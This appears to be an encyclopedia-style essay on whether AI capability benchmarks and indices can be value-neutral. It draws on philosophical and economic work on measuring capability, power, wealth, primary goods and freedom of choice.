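# Whether general-purpose AI capabilities can be measured in a value-neutral way

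## What a value-neutral measure of capability would be

Developers, buyers and regulators compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems by capability scores, which summarize how well each system does on a collection of tests. Many people take a higher score to mean more of a general resource that, like money, helps with whatever its holder wants. Such a score would be value-neutral if its ranking of systems did not depend on a judgment about which purposes matter. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether wealth, power and freedom can be measured this way. For AI systems, the question is which purposes one system serves better when it is called more capable than another.

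A ranking from late 2026 shows why the question needs an answer. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, an overall score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis computes from nine tests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on four of the nine tests. But it did worse at programming than Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, and worse on knowledge work than three other models, including Meta's Muse Wonder, which scored nine points lower on the index. A firm that wants software and a firm that wants office work done would both have reason to rank the models differently from the index, and differently from each other.

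### Capability, propensity, usefulness, intelligence

Capability means what a system can do under stated conditions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a paper on large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), defines it similarly as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". The paper avoids the word "intelligence" because researchers have no agreed definition of it and it may bring in assumptions from biology. Some critics add that calling something intelligent already implies praise.

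Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Reliability matters because a program that picks words at random will very occasionally answer a question correctly, but nobody would conclude that it can answer questions. The "if it tried" condition matters because a model can fail for reasons other than inability. In their running example, Kevin can tell a Ming vase from a forgery but still gets it wrong in a badly lit room. For a language model, the relevant conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking each next word, and changing either can raise the score without changing the model. Evaluators call the search for good conditions elicitation. A low score therefore shows that a system did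 not do the task under the conditions tested, and it takes a further inference to conclude that the system cannot do it.

A system's propensities are what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, draw the line between capability and propensity mathematically. For capabilities they take over a standard model from psychological testing, which gives the probability of success on a task as

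P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More capability always means a better chance. For propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

P = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency and A rescales the peak to 1. Success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their examples offers a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle gamble has the highest expected payoff, $15, and a reckless system will miss it just as a timid one will. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the propensity formula turns into the capability formula: a capability is a quantity of which a system cannot have too much, as far as success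 at the task goes.

A system can therefore fail at a task it has the ability to do. For example, a system that can assign staff to tasks in the most productive way will still assign them badly if it favours employees of one gender or age. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided test material for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power.

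Usefulness depends on the user as well as the system. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might manage to create malware with the help of a model that cannot create it alone. Conversely, a capable model is no use to people who cannot get it, and Google gave cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon first. Price matters too. On Tom's Hardware's figures, Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 13 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model scores only 32 on the same index, but someone with a lot of easy work may well be better off with it.

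Popularity also differs from capability. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from a Chinese technology site, ranks models by blind votes on the platform Arena. It warns that the votes reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. The order also changes with the task. In the last week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon came first in the general table and fourth in the table for building web interfaces.

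### Benchmarks, batteries and weights

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, adds that a benchmark is supposed to represent some task or capability, and that a community of researchers typically chooses it. A benchmark can fail to represent what it is supposed to. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. If its users will mostly give it reviews of romantic comedies, a test with a large share of those reviews measures what they care about, but the same test may be a poor one for other users.

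A battery is the collection of benchmarks used to compute an overall score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists three tests of knowledge work and two each of coding, science and general ability in the battery behind the Intelligence Index. A weight is how much a task, or a whole benchmark, counts in the total. Artificial Analysis also runs a Decision Index, which combines six evaluations, and lists the weight of each.

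Somebody has to choose the weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who rank countries on things like technology or the environment, states that "weights are essentially value judgements". Equal weighting is also a value judgement, because it treats all the components as worth the same, and someone still has to decide which components to treat equally. If each of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index battery counted the same, knowledge work would make up a third of the total and coding two ninths. If each of the four groups of tests counted the same, knowledge work and coding would each make up a quarter.

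The handbook's conclusion also covers weights produced by a statistical model. This is harder to accept because the people who fit such a model aren't trying to rank purposes, although someone did choose the tests that went into it.

### Value-free and value-neutral

*Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021) is an interview with Ian Carter, a political philosopher who devised a measure of how much freedom a person has. Carter distinguishes value-free concepts from value-neutral ones. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethically evaluative term. It is value-neutral if it does not imply that any one of a given set of rival ethical positions is superior to the others. Value-freeness is all or nothing, whereas value-neutrality comes in degrees and is always relative to the set. For example, a concept may be neutral among three moral theories but no longer neutral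 when a fourth is added.

van der Bijl (2019), in *Ethical detachment in defining freedom*, a thesis on Carter's proposal, reports the examples that he uses. "Cruel" is evaluative through and through, since nobody calls an act cruel without condemning it. "Slobber" describes a way of eating, and whether the speaker also means to express disgust depends on what the speaker thinks of table manners. A value-free definition can include slobbering and has to leave out cruelty. The two properties can also come apart. The idea of justice as equal liberty is evaluative, yet several rival theories share it, so it is neutral among them without being value-free. Carter does not believe that any concept is neutral among all conceivable ethical views.

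Applying this idea to capability scores requires treating the rivals as ends, meaning any goals for which someone might use a capability. These include goals that no moral theory recommends, such as a burglar's. A capability measure is then value-neutral to the extent that it does not favour one set of ends over competing ones.

### Four things that "neutral" may mean

People who call a capability score neutral, or deny that it is, may have any of four things in mind.

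Calling a measure value-neutral may mean that its definition contains no evaluative term. "The share of 500 programming problems for which the submitted program passes the checks" meets that condition, but "the share of answers that are good for the user" does not. Some capabilities are themselves defined in evaluative terms, such as the ability to write beautiful poetry, which Harding and Sharadin doubt any pre-specified benchmark could test.

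They may mean that the score does not favour some ends over others, which is a much stronger requirement. The programming score above is value-free, but a software firm can learn a great deal from it and a translator almost nothing. Treating capability as an all-purpose means, one that helps with a wide range of ends, requires this kind of neutrality.

The claim may also be that a higher score does not imply a better state of affairs. Harding and Sharadin include designing toxic molecules and writing effective phishing emails among the capabilities evaluators look for, and a higher score on either is bad news for most people. The mathematical property that more capability always helps is about success at the task, not whether anyone should want the task done.

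Finally, a score can be neutral in the sense that it doesn't depend on the system's own dispositions. Ordinary benchmark scores often do depend on them. A model that refuses a request scores zero on it, and a prompt that gets around the refusal raises the score without adding any ability. Romero and colleagues describe a similar effect with ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Including a model's level of this habit affected predictions of its success on reading benchmarks such as TimeQA, where the passage doesn't contain the answer to half the questions. Scores on such tests reflect a model's readiness to guess as well as its knowledge.

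These distinctions help in assessing the common charge that neutral benchmarks do not exist. Eriksson and colleagues find support for it across the literature they review, on the grounds that every test rests on normative as well as technical decisions. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that universal and neutral datasets do not exist, because no dataset can capture everything there is. Both points weaken the claim that a benchmark favours no ends, since a finite set of tasks will always suit some purposes better than others. But neither shows that a benchmark's definition must contain an evaluative term, and many definitions don't contain one.

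### Reasons for measuring and the result

The charge about normative decisions also needs care because values can motivate a measurement without determining its result. A doctor might take a patient's temperature because she wants him to live, and an heir might take it hoping he will die, but the thermometer would read 39.2 °C for both.

In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel discusses a more serious complaint against social scientists, that their values colour their findings and control how they assess the evidence. If that is true of a study, the researchers' values have affected its result.

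Carter's third term, "value-independent", describes a concept whose definition can be justified without appeal to ethics. The doctor's measurement does not meet this standard, and Carter does not claim that his own measure of freedom does. The economist Robert Sugden had argued against him that no measure of opportunity is value-neutral, because the choice of any measure depends on some evaluative outlook. Carter replies, in Carter and Costella, that this shows at most that no measure is value-independent. Someone can have ethical reasons for choosing a measure whose definition contains no ethical terms. The reply seems right, and it refutes the simple argument that evaluators' scores cannot be neutral because evaluators have values.

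The comparison with the doctor holds fully for a single benchmark. If an evaluator reports a coding score because her clients sell software, her motive has no effect on how many programs passed. The comparison holds only partly for an overall score. If she gives coding half the weight because software matters most to her clients, her motive determines the weight, and a different motive would have produced a different total. The formula still contains no ethical terms, so her index is value-free even though it favours software.

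### Three systems

In a hypothetical example, three systems, A, B and C, take tests of coding, medical advice and translation, each marked out of 100.

| System | Coding | Medical advice | Translation | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 45 | 61.7 | 56 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 48 | 50 | 51 | 50.2 |

With equal weights, A is ahead of B, but with a weight of 0.2 on coding and 0.4 on each of the others, B is ahead of A. If medical advice and translation split the remaining weight equally, A leads only when coding's weight is above about 0.29, so its lead under equal weights is narrow. A software firm and a clinic with many foreign patients could look at the same nine marks and disagree about which system is more capable overall, without either making a mistake.

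They cannot disagree in this way about B and C, because B scores higher on all three tests and so has the higher total under any positive weights. C scores higher than A on translation, 50 to 45, but its total can pass A's only if coding has a weight below one eighth.

A set of weights represents a set of ends only roughly, because it treats a point of coding as worth a fixed number of points of translation, and some ends allow no such exchange. In a weighted sum, as the OECD handbook explains, a surplus on one component makes up for a deficit on another. But A's 90 for coding doesn't help a patient who needs a translation that a system scoring 45 cannot produce. If the clinic needs at least 55 in both medical advice and translation, only B qualifies, whatever the totals.

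We should therefore ask of any ranking which ends it holds for. "A is more capable than B" holds for ends that depend enough on coding. "B is more capable than C" holds for every mix of the three tasks, which is a large class of ends but doesn't include all of them. For example, if C plays excellent chess and B can't play at all, a chess club should choose C.

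## Power and wealth as means to many ends

Chess clubs, clinics and software firms may want different AI systems, but all of them want money. Money and power are the usual examples of all-purpose means, and people tried to measure both long before AI benchmarks existed. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means to obtain some future apparent good". The word "apparent" keeps the definition neutral between ends, because the good only has to seem good to the man himself. A burglar's ladder is part of his power, just as a doctor's training is part of hers. But the definition gives no way to compare their power, because a ladder and medical training are different kinds of means.

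### Resources, conversion and results

People have to convert their means into the goods they want. A baker, for example, uses flour, an oven and some skill to make bread. An observer can measure the baker's resources by weighing the flour, or the results by counting the loaves.

Weighing flour requires no opinion about what the flour is for, but it rates a good baker and a bad one equally if they have the same amount. Counting loaves captures the difference in skill. If one baker makes bread and the other makes cakes, however, someone has to decide how many loaves a cake is worth. Much of the argument about measuring power and wealth is over whether it is easier to accept a measure that ignores skill or one that requires a judgment about the value of different results.

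The philosopher Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), named two mistakes. The vehicle fallacy is confusing power with resources, and the exercise fallacy is confusing power with its use. The distinction between a power, its vehicle and its exercise comes from Anthony Kenny's *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). Whisky has the power to intoxicate even in an unopened bottle. The alcohol in it is the vehicle of that power, and someone getting drunk is its exercise.

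Lukes (2021), in *Power*, gives political examples of both fallacies. Military analysts commit the vehicle fallacy when they equate power with weapons, and the United States found in Vietnam and postwar Iraq that military superiority is not the same as power. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl committed the exercise fallacy when they equated power with winning disputed decisions. By that test, the most powerful member of a committee could be the one who waits to see which way the majority is leaning and votes with it. The test also misses anyone who keeps a proposal from coming to a vote, an objection that Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, traces to Bachrach and Baratz. Lukes still treats resources and victories as evidence of power, but not as power itself, which is a capacity that its holder may never use.

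Results also depend on what other people want. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) describe the political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, the increase in that probability if you try. For Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, that makes Mexico luckier but no more powerful. Suppose one minister gets her way 80% of the time without trying and 85% of the time when she tries, while another goes from 10% to 60%. The first gets her way more often, but trying adds only 5 percentage points to her success rate, compared with 50 for the second.

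A definition of power can be based on outcomes without committing the exercise fallacy, which is to equate power with its use. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, so unused power still counts.

Keith Dowding defends measuring resources in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008). He argues that the vehicle fallacy is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally, since the power of money depends on how it is distributed. If two people bid for the only house in a village, the one with $300,000 beats the one with $250,000. If both fortunes double, the same person gets the house and neither bidder has gained an advantage over the other. This seems right for contests, but it makes measuring resources less simple than it looked, because nobody can tell what $300,000 will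 buy without knowing what the other bidders have and want.

### Comparing overall power

Whether an agent can bring about a particular outcome is a question of fact, though the answer depends on guesses about what would happen in other circumstances. Lukes thinks the real difficulty begins when we add powers up. If one agent can bring about everything that another can and more besides, the first has more power. This is the same kind of dominance as when one AI system beats another on every test. Usually, though, each agent can bring about some outcomes that the other can't.

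Lukes argues that "value judgments will always be necessary" in assessing overall power, since somebody has to determine which outcomes matter more. He has the power to move air when he speaks, for example, but nobody would give it much weight. In his better example, one judge can impose a death sentence, while another can't but has a wider range of lesser sentences. Most people would say that the first has more power, although the second has more sentences to choose from. Lukes would decide which outcomes matter more by their effect on people's interests, but what those interests are is also morally and politically disputed.

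"Always" is too strong, because his own case of one agent's powers including another's needs no such judgment. Someone could also count outcomes regardless of importance. But the count would depend on how finely they divide the world into outcomes, and few people have a use for a measure that ranks the second judge above the first.

Lukes and Haglund go further and argue that every conception of power is normatively loaded. They reject the hope that people with different moral and political views could at least agree on who is powerful. Their test case is Dowding's claim that capitalists are often "systematically lucky". On his account, electoral constraints and short time horizons keep any government from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists get much of what they want without acting. He allows that politicians' fear of provoking business may also play a part. Lukes and Haglund reply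 that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, and that calling this luck removes inequality from political argument.

They are right that the choice of definition changes the list of powerful people, but opponents could still agree on the list once they had agreed on a definition. A socialist and a banker could both apply Barry's distinction to the same facts and reach the same answer, then disagree about whether that kind of luck is fair. As Ian Carter replied to Robert Sugden about measuring freedom, values can guide the choice of a measure without being part of its definition.

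### Rawls's primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wanted to compare people's shares in a society without first deciding whose way of life is best. He proposed comparing their primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. The social primary goods are rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. A nun, an athlete and a scholar live for different things, but Rawls thought that each could do more for her own ends with more of these goods. Primary goods therefore measure what people can put toward their ends, and Rawls chose them because he wanted a measure that was neutral between those ends.

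Thomas Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods do not serve all ends equally. Liberty and income are very useful to someone with a private plan of life, but less useful to someone whose idea of a good life requires a particular kind of society, such as one with certain economic relations between its members. Adina Schwartz made a related objection in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), using the example of a socialist who believes that having more than a modest amount of wealth would make his life worse. Rawls could answer that nobody has to accept a larger share than he wants. But other people's pursuit of wealth may be what keeps the socialist from the life he wants, and he can't stop that by giving away his own money.

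In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) and *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls replied by redefining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, who can act on principles of justice and can form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He accepted that some ways of life would do badly under this arrangement, and held that no society can make room for every way of life. The reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim that made primary goods look like a generic resource, which was that they help with almost any end. That claim was factual, and evidence could count against it. Rawls replaced it with a moral claim about what free and equal citizens need, so the resulting measure is neutral only among people who share this picture of citizens.

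The economist Amartya Sen attacked the conversion step. In *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture, he pointed out that what people need to live equally well varies with their health, climate, location, working conditions and body size. On the same income, a person who can't walk can't get about town as well as a person who can. Sen saw an element of fetishism in Rawls's approach, because it treats goods as an advantage in themselves when the advantage lies in a relation between goods and persons. He proposed comparing what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. A person's capability in this sense depends on ramps and bus routes as well as on legs, so it's broader than the capability of an AI system in a test. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already made Sen's point about differing needs in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). His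 example was a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people, so the same income would hardly make him equal to a healthy person.

Rawls answered that his theory begins with citizens whose capacities fall within a normal range, and that legislators can deal with special medical needs later, when they know how common these are and what treatment costs. But if the measure applies only when people convert resources into abilities at roughly similar rates, it is of little use for assessing people for whom conversion is the problem. Rawls also argued that a public standard of justice needs information that citizens can check. This favors measuring inputs, since a tax office can find out a person's income much more easily than what she is able to do and be. Sen's alternative has the usual problem of output measures, because it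 needs a way to rank very different abilities, and he accepted that some pairs might stay unranked.

Even if people convert goods equally well, Rawls still has to combine several goods into an index. His difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group, so applying it requires knowing who is worst off. Rawls reduced the problem by giving basic liberties priority over everything else, so that his index had to weigh mainly income and wealth against the powers that go with positions of authority. Arrow answered that the difficulty remains as long as there is more than one good to weigh, and that it is in principle as hard as comparing different people's satisfaction, which Rawls had introduced primary goods largely to avoid. Allan Gibbard, in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), found that Rawls gave no adequate directions for constructing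 the index, and suggested a version of the principle that uses a partial ordering of people's prospects instead.

The weights are hard to choose. Suppose the index treats one unit of authority as equal to $10,000 of income, and a manager gives up one unit for an extra $5,000. She prefers the new arrangement, but her score falls. If the weights followed her own preferences, her score would rise. But the index would then measure how well people satisfy their preferences and would no longer be a neutral measure of the goods they hold.

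### National power

To measure national power, scholars of international relations have had to combine quantities as different as soldiers and steel. Their best-known index, the Composite Index of National Capability, comes from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer founded. It averages a country's shares of the world total for six inputs: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. One percent of the world's military personnel therefore counts for as much as one percent of its iron and steel production.

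David Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, argued that analysts tend to exaggerate the fungibility of power resources, meaning how readily a state can use resources acquired for one purpose to serve another. He also criticized treating military force as the "ultimate" basis of power. In one of his examples, an aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs may be worse than useless in a crisis that calls for conventional ones if there's no time to reload. Money is more fungible, because a shop takes the same dollars from a farmer and a dentist. Politics has no such currency, so a country with influence to spare in trade talks can't exchange the surplus at a known rate for a neighbour's cooperation over a border.

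For this reason Baldwin required any statement about power to specify, or at least imply, who influences whom with respect to what. A country can gain power in one respect while losing it in another, so a single total has no clear meaning. Still, kinds of power can be exchanged for one another to varying degrees. Rich countries can buy many kinds of influence, and an index that ignores the differences might predict events fairly well.

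Michael Beckley tested this in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He objected that the usual indices count gross resources and leave out the costs of running a country. A large population produces a lot, but the country must also feed, police and protect it. Net resources are what remains for use abroad after the costs of production, welfare and security. Since nobody keeps full accounts of those costs, Beckley approximated net resources by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per head.

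The two approaches can rank countries in opposite orders. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated China's GDP in 1870 at about 190 billion in 1990 dollars and Britain's at about 100 billion, so in gross terms China was nearly twice as strong. But he put output per head at about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. Multiplying the two figures for each country puts Britain ahead by about three to one. By then Britain had won both Opium Wars against China.

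Beckley examined long rivalries in which one side led on gross indicators and the other had more net resources, including those between Britain and China and between Japan and China. In these cases the side with more net resources prevailed. He also compared the measures on about two hundred years of disputes and wars involving great powers, and the net measure predicted the outcomes better.

Beckley's results show that we can use evidence to choose between two measures of a resource without judging which countries deserve to win. This works only because he fixed the end in advance, as prevailing over other states. For another end, such as influence over how much carbon dioxide the world emits, size alone may well be the better measure. There is also little reason to expect the exact formula to hold elsewhere. GDP times GDP per head is GDP squared divided by population, and a historian explaining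 trade agreements might find that a different exponent on GDP works better.

### Money and prices

Money comes closer than anything else to a neutral measure. If two people face the same prices, the one with $14 can buy everything that the one with $13 can and still have a dollar left. The larger sum dominates the smaller one in this sense, so we can rank them without asking what either person wants. Exchange lets us rank goods in the same way, even when neither good dominates the other to begin with.

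Suppose holding X is 10 sacks of grain and 4 rolls of cloth, and holding Y is 6 sacks and 7 rolls. If a sack and a roll each cost $1, X is worth $14 and Y is worth $13, so the owner of X could sell everything, buy all of Y and keep $1. If cloth goes up to $2 a roll, X is worth $18 and Y is worth $20, so the owner of Y could buy all of X and keep $2. The order has reversed although both owners have the same goods as before. X is worth more as long as a roll costs less than one and a third times as much as a sack.

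Market prices also depend on people's ends. The price of cloth may rise because more people want to sew, or because the people who want to sew have become richer. A ranking by market value therefore reflects the ends of all buyers, but gives more weight to those of richer buyers. The ranking is useful to an owner who can trade, but one who can't will prefer X if she needs food and Y if she needs clothes, whatever they sell for in a distant market.

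Money has other limits. Some things aren't for sale, and a large enough purchase raises the price of the thing being bought. The examples of the house bidders and the haemophiliac show that Dowding's point about contests and Sen's point about conversion also apply to money.

Economists have worked out when a comparison of quantities stops depending on the prices one chooses for reference. The standard treatment is *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974), by Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy. Let e(p, u) be the smallest amount of money with which a person can reach a level of satisfaction u at prices p. We can then compare the satisfaction that she gets from Y and from X by what each would cost to reach:

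Q = e(p, u_Y) / e(p, u_X).

In general, Q changes with the reference prices p. It is the same at all reference prices only if her preferences are homothetic, meaning that multiplying two holdings by the same number never changes which of them she prefers. At given prices, the share of such a person's budget that goes to each good stays the same as she gets richer. The cost then splits into two factors, e(p, u) = c(p) f(u), and c(p) cancels from the numerator and denominator of Q. Real households don't meet this condition, since poor families generally spend a larger share of their income on food than rich ones.

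Even if they did, the index would still depend on people's ends, though not on prices. Suppose one person's satisfaction is the square root of the product of grain and cloth, while another, who cares more about grain, has satisfaction equal to grain to the power of three quarters times cloth to the power of one quarter. At any reference prices, the first person gets about 2.5% more from Y than from X, and the second gets over a quarter more from X than from Y. Both have homothetic preferences, but they rank the two holdings in opposite orders. Samuelson and Swamy's condition removes the dependence on prices only after someone has decided whose preferences to use.

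### When a resource is generic

Something can count as a generic resource to the extent that it is useful for a broad range of ends, converts into results at a stable rate, and can be exchanged for what a particular end requires.

Money meets the first condition well, unlike nuclear bombers. Lukes compares power over a single issue to wealth that can buy only a few things, and says that power over many issues is fungible because its holder can use it in several ways. But exchangeability requires terms of exchange, and if these vary from one occasion to the next, so does the ranking of what people hold, as in the grain and cloth example.

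The second condition matters because a total is of little use if the same amount does a great deal for one holder and nothing for another. Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, argues that a general theory of power would have to identify a stable capacity, one that doesn't depend on the peculiarities of a situation. In one of his examples, a boss can make her employees work late because they fear she will fire them, but her firings take effect only because everyone else, including the personnel department and the security guards, likes her and can't bear to see her sad. Her power is real, but she would lose it if she became less lovable, and we can't infer anything from it about other bosses. Menge finds no stable capacity in theories that base power on force, resources or collective acceptance, though he doesn't claim to have ruled out every possible theory. It is also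 less of a problem that the same amount does more for some holders than for others if we know how large the difference is. A government that knows what haemophilia costs, for example, can add that amount to a patient's income.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), in *The Machinery of Power*, an unpublished paper on AI, suggest why something might meet the third condition. They adopt Dahl's definition, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. On their account, A can do this by restricting B's actions, offering incentives, giving instructions or persuading. All four methods require A to collect data about B, process it to decide on a response, and carry out the response. For example, a speed camera bounces radio waves off a car, computes its speed, reads the licence plate, looks up the driver and triggers a letter with a fine. An employer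 who monitors staff, or a campaign that picks which voters to write to, goes through similar steps.

A technology that does such tasks well is therefore useful to many people who want power for different purposes. Shevlane and Dafoe call it a general-purpose power technology, and their older examples include writing, cameras and locks. The US government took seven years to produce the tables for its 1880 census, but only two for the more complicated 1890 census, when it had punched-card machines. They argue that AI belongs on the list because it can process information that older computers couldn't. It can use images, speech and text, identify people, judge behaviour against a wide range of concepts, and predict how someone will respond.

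A technology can serve many ends without being traded for anything else. The same camera helps a shopkeeper and a secret policeman. But Shevlane and Dafoe hold that doing the tasks involved in exercising power is necessary but rarely sufficient. The power-holder also needs "background power resources", such as money, reputation or the authority to impose a fine, so the two authors expect that in many areas AI will strengthen those who already have authority. The same technology therefore gives different people different amounts of power. Their argument covers only ends that require changing someone else's behavior, so it doesn't show that a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem alone has reason to value the technology.

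Breadth also doesn't make up for a lack of exchangeability when the end requires something specific. In the example of the three AI systems, A scored 90 for coding and 45 for translation, but its owner can't trade thirty points of coding for fifteen of translation. If system B is for sale, he can rent A out to a software firm and buy B with the income, but then he is exchanging money, at market prices for coding and translation.

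## Measuring freedom of choice without valuing the options

Money is useful to people with very different goals because they can decide what to buy with it. Economists and political philosophers have also tried to measure freedom of choice itself, based on all the options open to a person, which they call her opportunity set. A diner's opportunity set, for example, is the menu minus whatever the kitchen has run out of. The obvious way to compare how much freedom two menus offer, without judging whether fish is better than lamb, is to count the dishes.

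### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to count. Let A ≽ B mean that set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ~ B that the two offer the same. The axioms are:

- No choice: a set with one option offers no choice at all, so all such sets are equal. {x} ~ {y}.
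- Expansion: two options offer more than one. {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Suppose the ranking is also transitive, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. Then, for finite sets, it must be

A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|,

where |A| is the number of options in A.

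Short menus show why. The no-choice axiom gives {fish} ~ {soup}, and adding lamb to both gives {fish, lamb} ~ {soup, lamb}. It also gives {lamb} ~ {salad}, and adding soup to both gives {soup, lamb} ~ {soup, salad}. By transitivity, {fish, lamb} ~ {soup, salad}. Swapping one dish at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same length rank equally. The expansion axiom gives {fish, lamb} ≻ {fish}, and adding soup to both gives {fish, lamb, soup} ≻ {fish, soup}, so every menu of three dishes ranks above every menu of two.

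Pattanaik and Xu called counting options a "naive principle" and noted that a blue car and a train seem to offer more freedom of choice than a blue car and a red car, although each set has two members. The problem comes from the independence axiom. A train alone and a red car alone count as equal, so the axiom requires them to stay equal when a blue car is added to each. But the blue car adds a lot of choice for someone who had only the train and very little for someone who already had a red car.

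### Whose preferences

Amartya Sen rejected the no-choice axiom. In his example, one person is allowed only to walk home from the office, and another is allowed only to hop home on one leg. Sen found it absurd to call them equally free, since almost anyone would rather walk. The expansion axiom also looks doubtful, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. Sen concluded that we can't separate how free people are from what they prefer.

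If we used only the person's own present preferences, however, we might rank each menu by the dish she likes best. A menu with nothing but steak would then give a steak lover as much freedom as a menu with steak and twenty other dishes. A prisoner would also count as freer if we got him to like his cell.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, in *Evaluating Choice* (1982), instead judged options by the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. An option is significant if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. This contradicts the no-choice axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant. The no-choice axiom gives {hop} ~ {walk}, and {walk} ~ {walk, hop} because hopping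 is insignificant. By transitivity, {walk, hop} would have to offer more freedom than itself. So we can't just exclude insignificant options and leave the rest of the counting approach unchanged.

### Carter's measure of overall freedom

Ian Carter began by asking why anyone would want to know how much freedom people have. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he distinguished the specific value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion, from the non-specific value of freedom as such. A woman who doesn't want to leave her country still has reason to want an open border, because her plans may change or turn out to be mistaken. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, lists this fallibility among the liberal reasons for neutrality, and adds that everyone can learn from ways of living that most people would have advised against. In these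 arguments, freedom is useful for ends that nobody can yet name, as savings are useful before their owner knows what she will buy.

In Carter and Costella, Carter argues that if freedom has this kind of value, we need to know how much of it a person has overall, and that the amount can't depend on how good her options are. He therefore measures it by the extent of the physical changes she could make without other people preventing her.

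Carter measures freedom by counting combinations of actions rather than single actions. Suppose an employee can criticize her boss or keep quiet, and can stay in her job or leave. She can do any one of these things, but if her boss fires anyone who criticizes him, she can't both criticize him and stay, so only three of the four combinations are open to her. Each combination is weighted by its probability. If the boss would fire a critic only 60% of the time, criticizing him and staying counts as 0.4, and her total is 3.4 out of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that people who can reach their goals only by bowing and scraping to a master are less free on this measure than people who can reach the same goals unconditionally, because fewer combinations are open to them.

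This measure differs from Pattanaik and Xu's count even when there is only one option. A prisoner who may only walk round the yard and a tourist who may only follow her guide round Rome both have no choice, but the tourist covers more ground. Carter thinks that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice. As the example illustrates, the no-choice axiom is much more plausible as a claim about choice than about freedom.

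### Traffic lights and churches

Charles Taylor, in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights per head. Only a minority of Londoners worship in public, but nearly all have to stop at red lights. If we count the acts that each state prevents, Albania may be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, and concluded that freedom depends on how significant the prevented acts are to human purposes.

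A defender of Carter's measure can first dispute the count. A red light rules out only the combinations of actions in which a driver crosses one junction during one half-minute, while a ban on worship rules out every combination that includes worship, on any day of a person's life. A state that enforces such a ban must also restrict what people print, where they meet and whom they teach. Albania is therefore probably less free on a full count.

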